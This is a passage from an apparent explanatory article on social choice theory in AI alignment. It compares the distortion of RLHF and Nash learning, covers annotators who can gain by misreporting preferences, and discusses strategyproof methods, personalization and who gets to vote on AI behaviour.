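When k is 5, this is 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than about 39 percent of the best average. Asking each user for more comparisons does not help methods, such as RLHF and Nash learning, that satisfy a version of the rule against electing a Condorcet loser. That rule can conflict with choosing the answer that has the highest average value, as it does in the table, where x is both that answer and the Condorcet loser.

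Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that the bound allows, whatever pairs people compare and however far the language model may drift. RLHF does worse. Without a limit on drift, its distortion is at least about k when k is large, which is twice the distortion of Nash learning, and at most on the order of k². With a limit on drift, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k, and it has no upper bound if the two answers in a comparison are not independent draws. The analysis also applies to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank AI models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes.

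These are worst cases, and RLHF can do better than Nash learning in ordinary ones. In the experiment with colors, suppose each of the five people values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their third at 0. Blue, the majority's choice, has an average value of 0.6, and red, the choice of RLHF, has 0.7. A better worst case therefore doesn't show that Nash learning is the better method for average benefit. That depends on which populations are common, which the theorems don't cover.

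The comparison also assumes, as score voting does, that one person's 0.5 means the same as another's. The average can also be good even when one group is badly served. If 60 percent of users value only x and 40 percent value only y, Nash learning always gives x, and the smaller group gets no benefit. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends the idea of distortion from the whole population to the groups within it.

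### Can annotators gain by lying?

Nash learning can reward dishonesty. In the example about cars, suppose five of the 35 annotators who rank the answers BCA falsely report CBA. B now beats C by only 70 to 30, and the probabilities change.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Five report CBA | 44% | 22% | 33% |

The five voters made their favorite more likely to win, and their least favorite less likely, by ranking their favorite lower. This happens because maximal lotteries behave strangely in cycles, where beating another candidate by a larger margin can reduce a candidate's chances.

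In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) look for methods under which nobody can gain by lying. They assume that an answer's value to each person is a weighted sum of fixed features, and that people differ only in their weights. The AI system faces many decisions, each between two options.

One way to prevent exaggeration is to hold a separate vote on each choice between two options and count only which option each person prefers. A strong preference then counts the same as a weak one, so exaggerating does not help. This does not contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies only when at least three options can win. But it does not resolve cycles. In separate votes on the three answers about cars, the annotators would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and we would still not know what the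 chatbot should say.

Another option is to pick one person at random and follow that person's preferences. Nobody can gain by lying, because a false report matters only if the person who made it is picked, and then it only hurts them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one trained model can give each person the same average benefit as this lottery, exactly or as closely as developers like, without drawing lots. In the 55-voter example, however, the most likely result of the lottery would be A, the Condorcet loser.

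Both methods start from preferences that people have already reported in full. Wojtowicz and colleagues contrast this with work by Kleine Buening and colleagues on annotators who manipulate individual labels. Kleine Buening's group proposes taking the median of several fitted models, which limits any one annotator's influence and leaves annotators little to gain from lying.

### How far is training like an election?

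In a 2024 position paper, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that voting theory should guide AI training when people's feedback conflicts. Holliday and Pacuit, who devised Split Cycle, are among the co-authors. The strongest reason to agree is that training must combine people's judgments somehow, so developers use a voting rule whether they think about it or not. Halpern and colleagues add that the theory provides precise tests for those rules and alternatives to them.

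But unlike an election, which has to produce one winner for everybody, a chatbot can answer users differently. If a user's group were known, the chatbot could take a side for the first group, set out both sides for the second and decline for the third, and the cycle would no longer matter. Similarly, the chatbot that stopped mentioning Pell Grants could mention them to the students who need them. For much of what people ask, answering users differently is better than using any voting rule to choose one behavior for everyone.

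Letting each user choose how an AI behaves does not work when an answer affects other people. Wojtowicz and colleagues test their methods on people's preferences about allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, where one person's gain may be another's loss. Whether a chatbot should help someone write a convincing fake news story also concerns more people than the user who asks. These cases require a common rule, so the problem of combining opinions remains.

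When there is a cycle, developers can also have the language model write another answer. A fourth answer about cars, such as one that sets out both sides and then gives a frank opinion, might beat the other three. McKelvey's theorem is a reason for caution, because when people disagree about several things at once, some further answer will usually beat the new one.

What counts as an option depends partly on the reward model. In the example about cars, suppose the model's features record only whether the chatbot takes a side. Dong and colleagues explain why such a model would not represent a cycle. B and C have the same features, so the model learns that an answer that takes a side wins 52.5 percent of the time on average, and it gives A a slightly higher score. The data then omit the disagreement between B and C, which nobody has settled.

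Voters also rank the actual candidates, whereas training has to extrapolate from a few judgments. Halpern and colleagues list three ways it does so: from the answers people compared to new answers, from the prompts in the data to new prompts, and from the annotators to a much wider population of users. Voting theory covers how to combine existing rankings, but nobody has given most of the rankings that matter for a chatbot. A method that satisfies every voting principle on its training data may therefore violate those principles on new questions.

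The law determines who can vote in an election, but the company that hires the annotators or selects the users usually decides who votes on an AI system's behavior. That choice can matter more than the voting rule. If 55 of the 100 annotators in the example about cars had ranked A first, 35 had ranked B first and ten had ranked C first, A would have had an outright majority and there would have been no cycle. *Jackpot!* warns that without a representative sample, its method could train an AI system on the wrong set of values. But it is not obvious whether the sample should represent a chatbot's users, the citizens of the country where it operates or everyone its answers might affect, and a voting rule does not settle that question.
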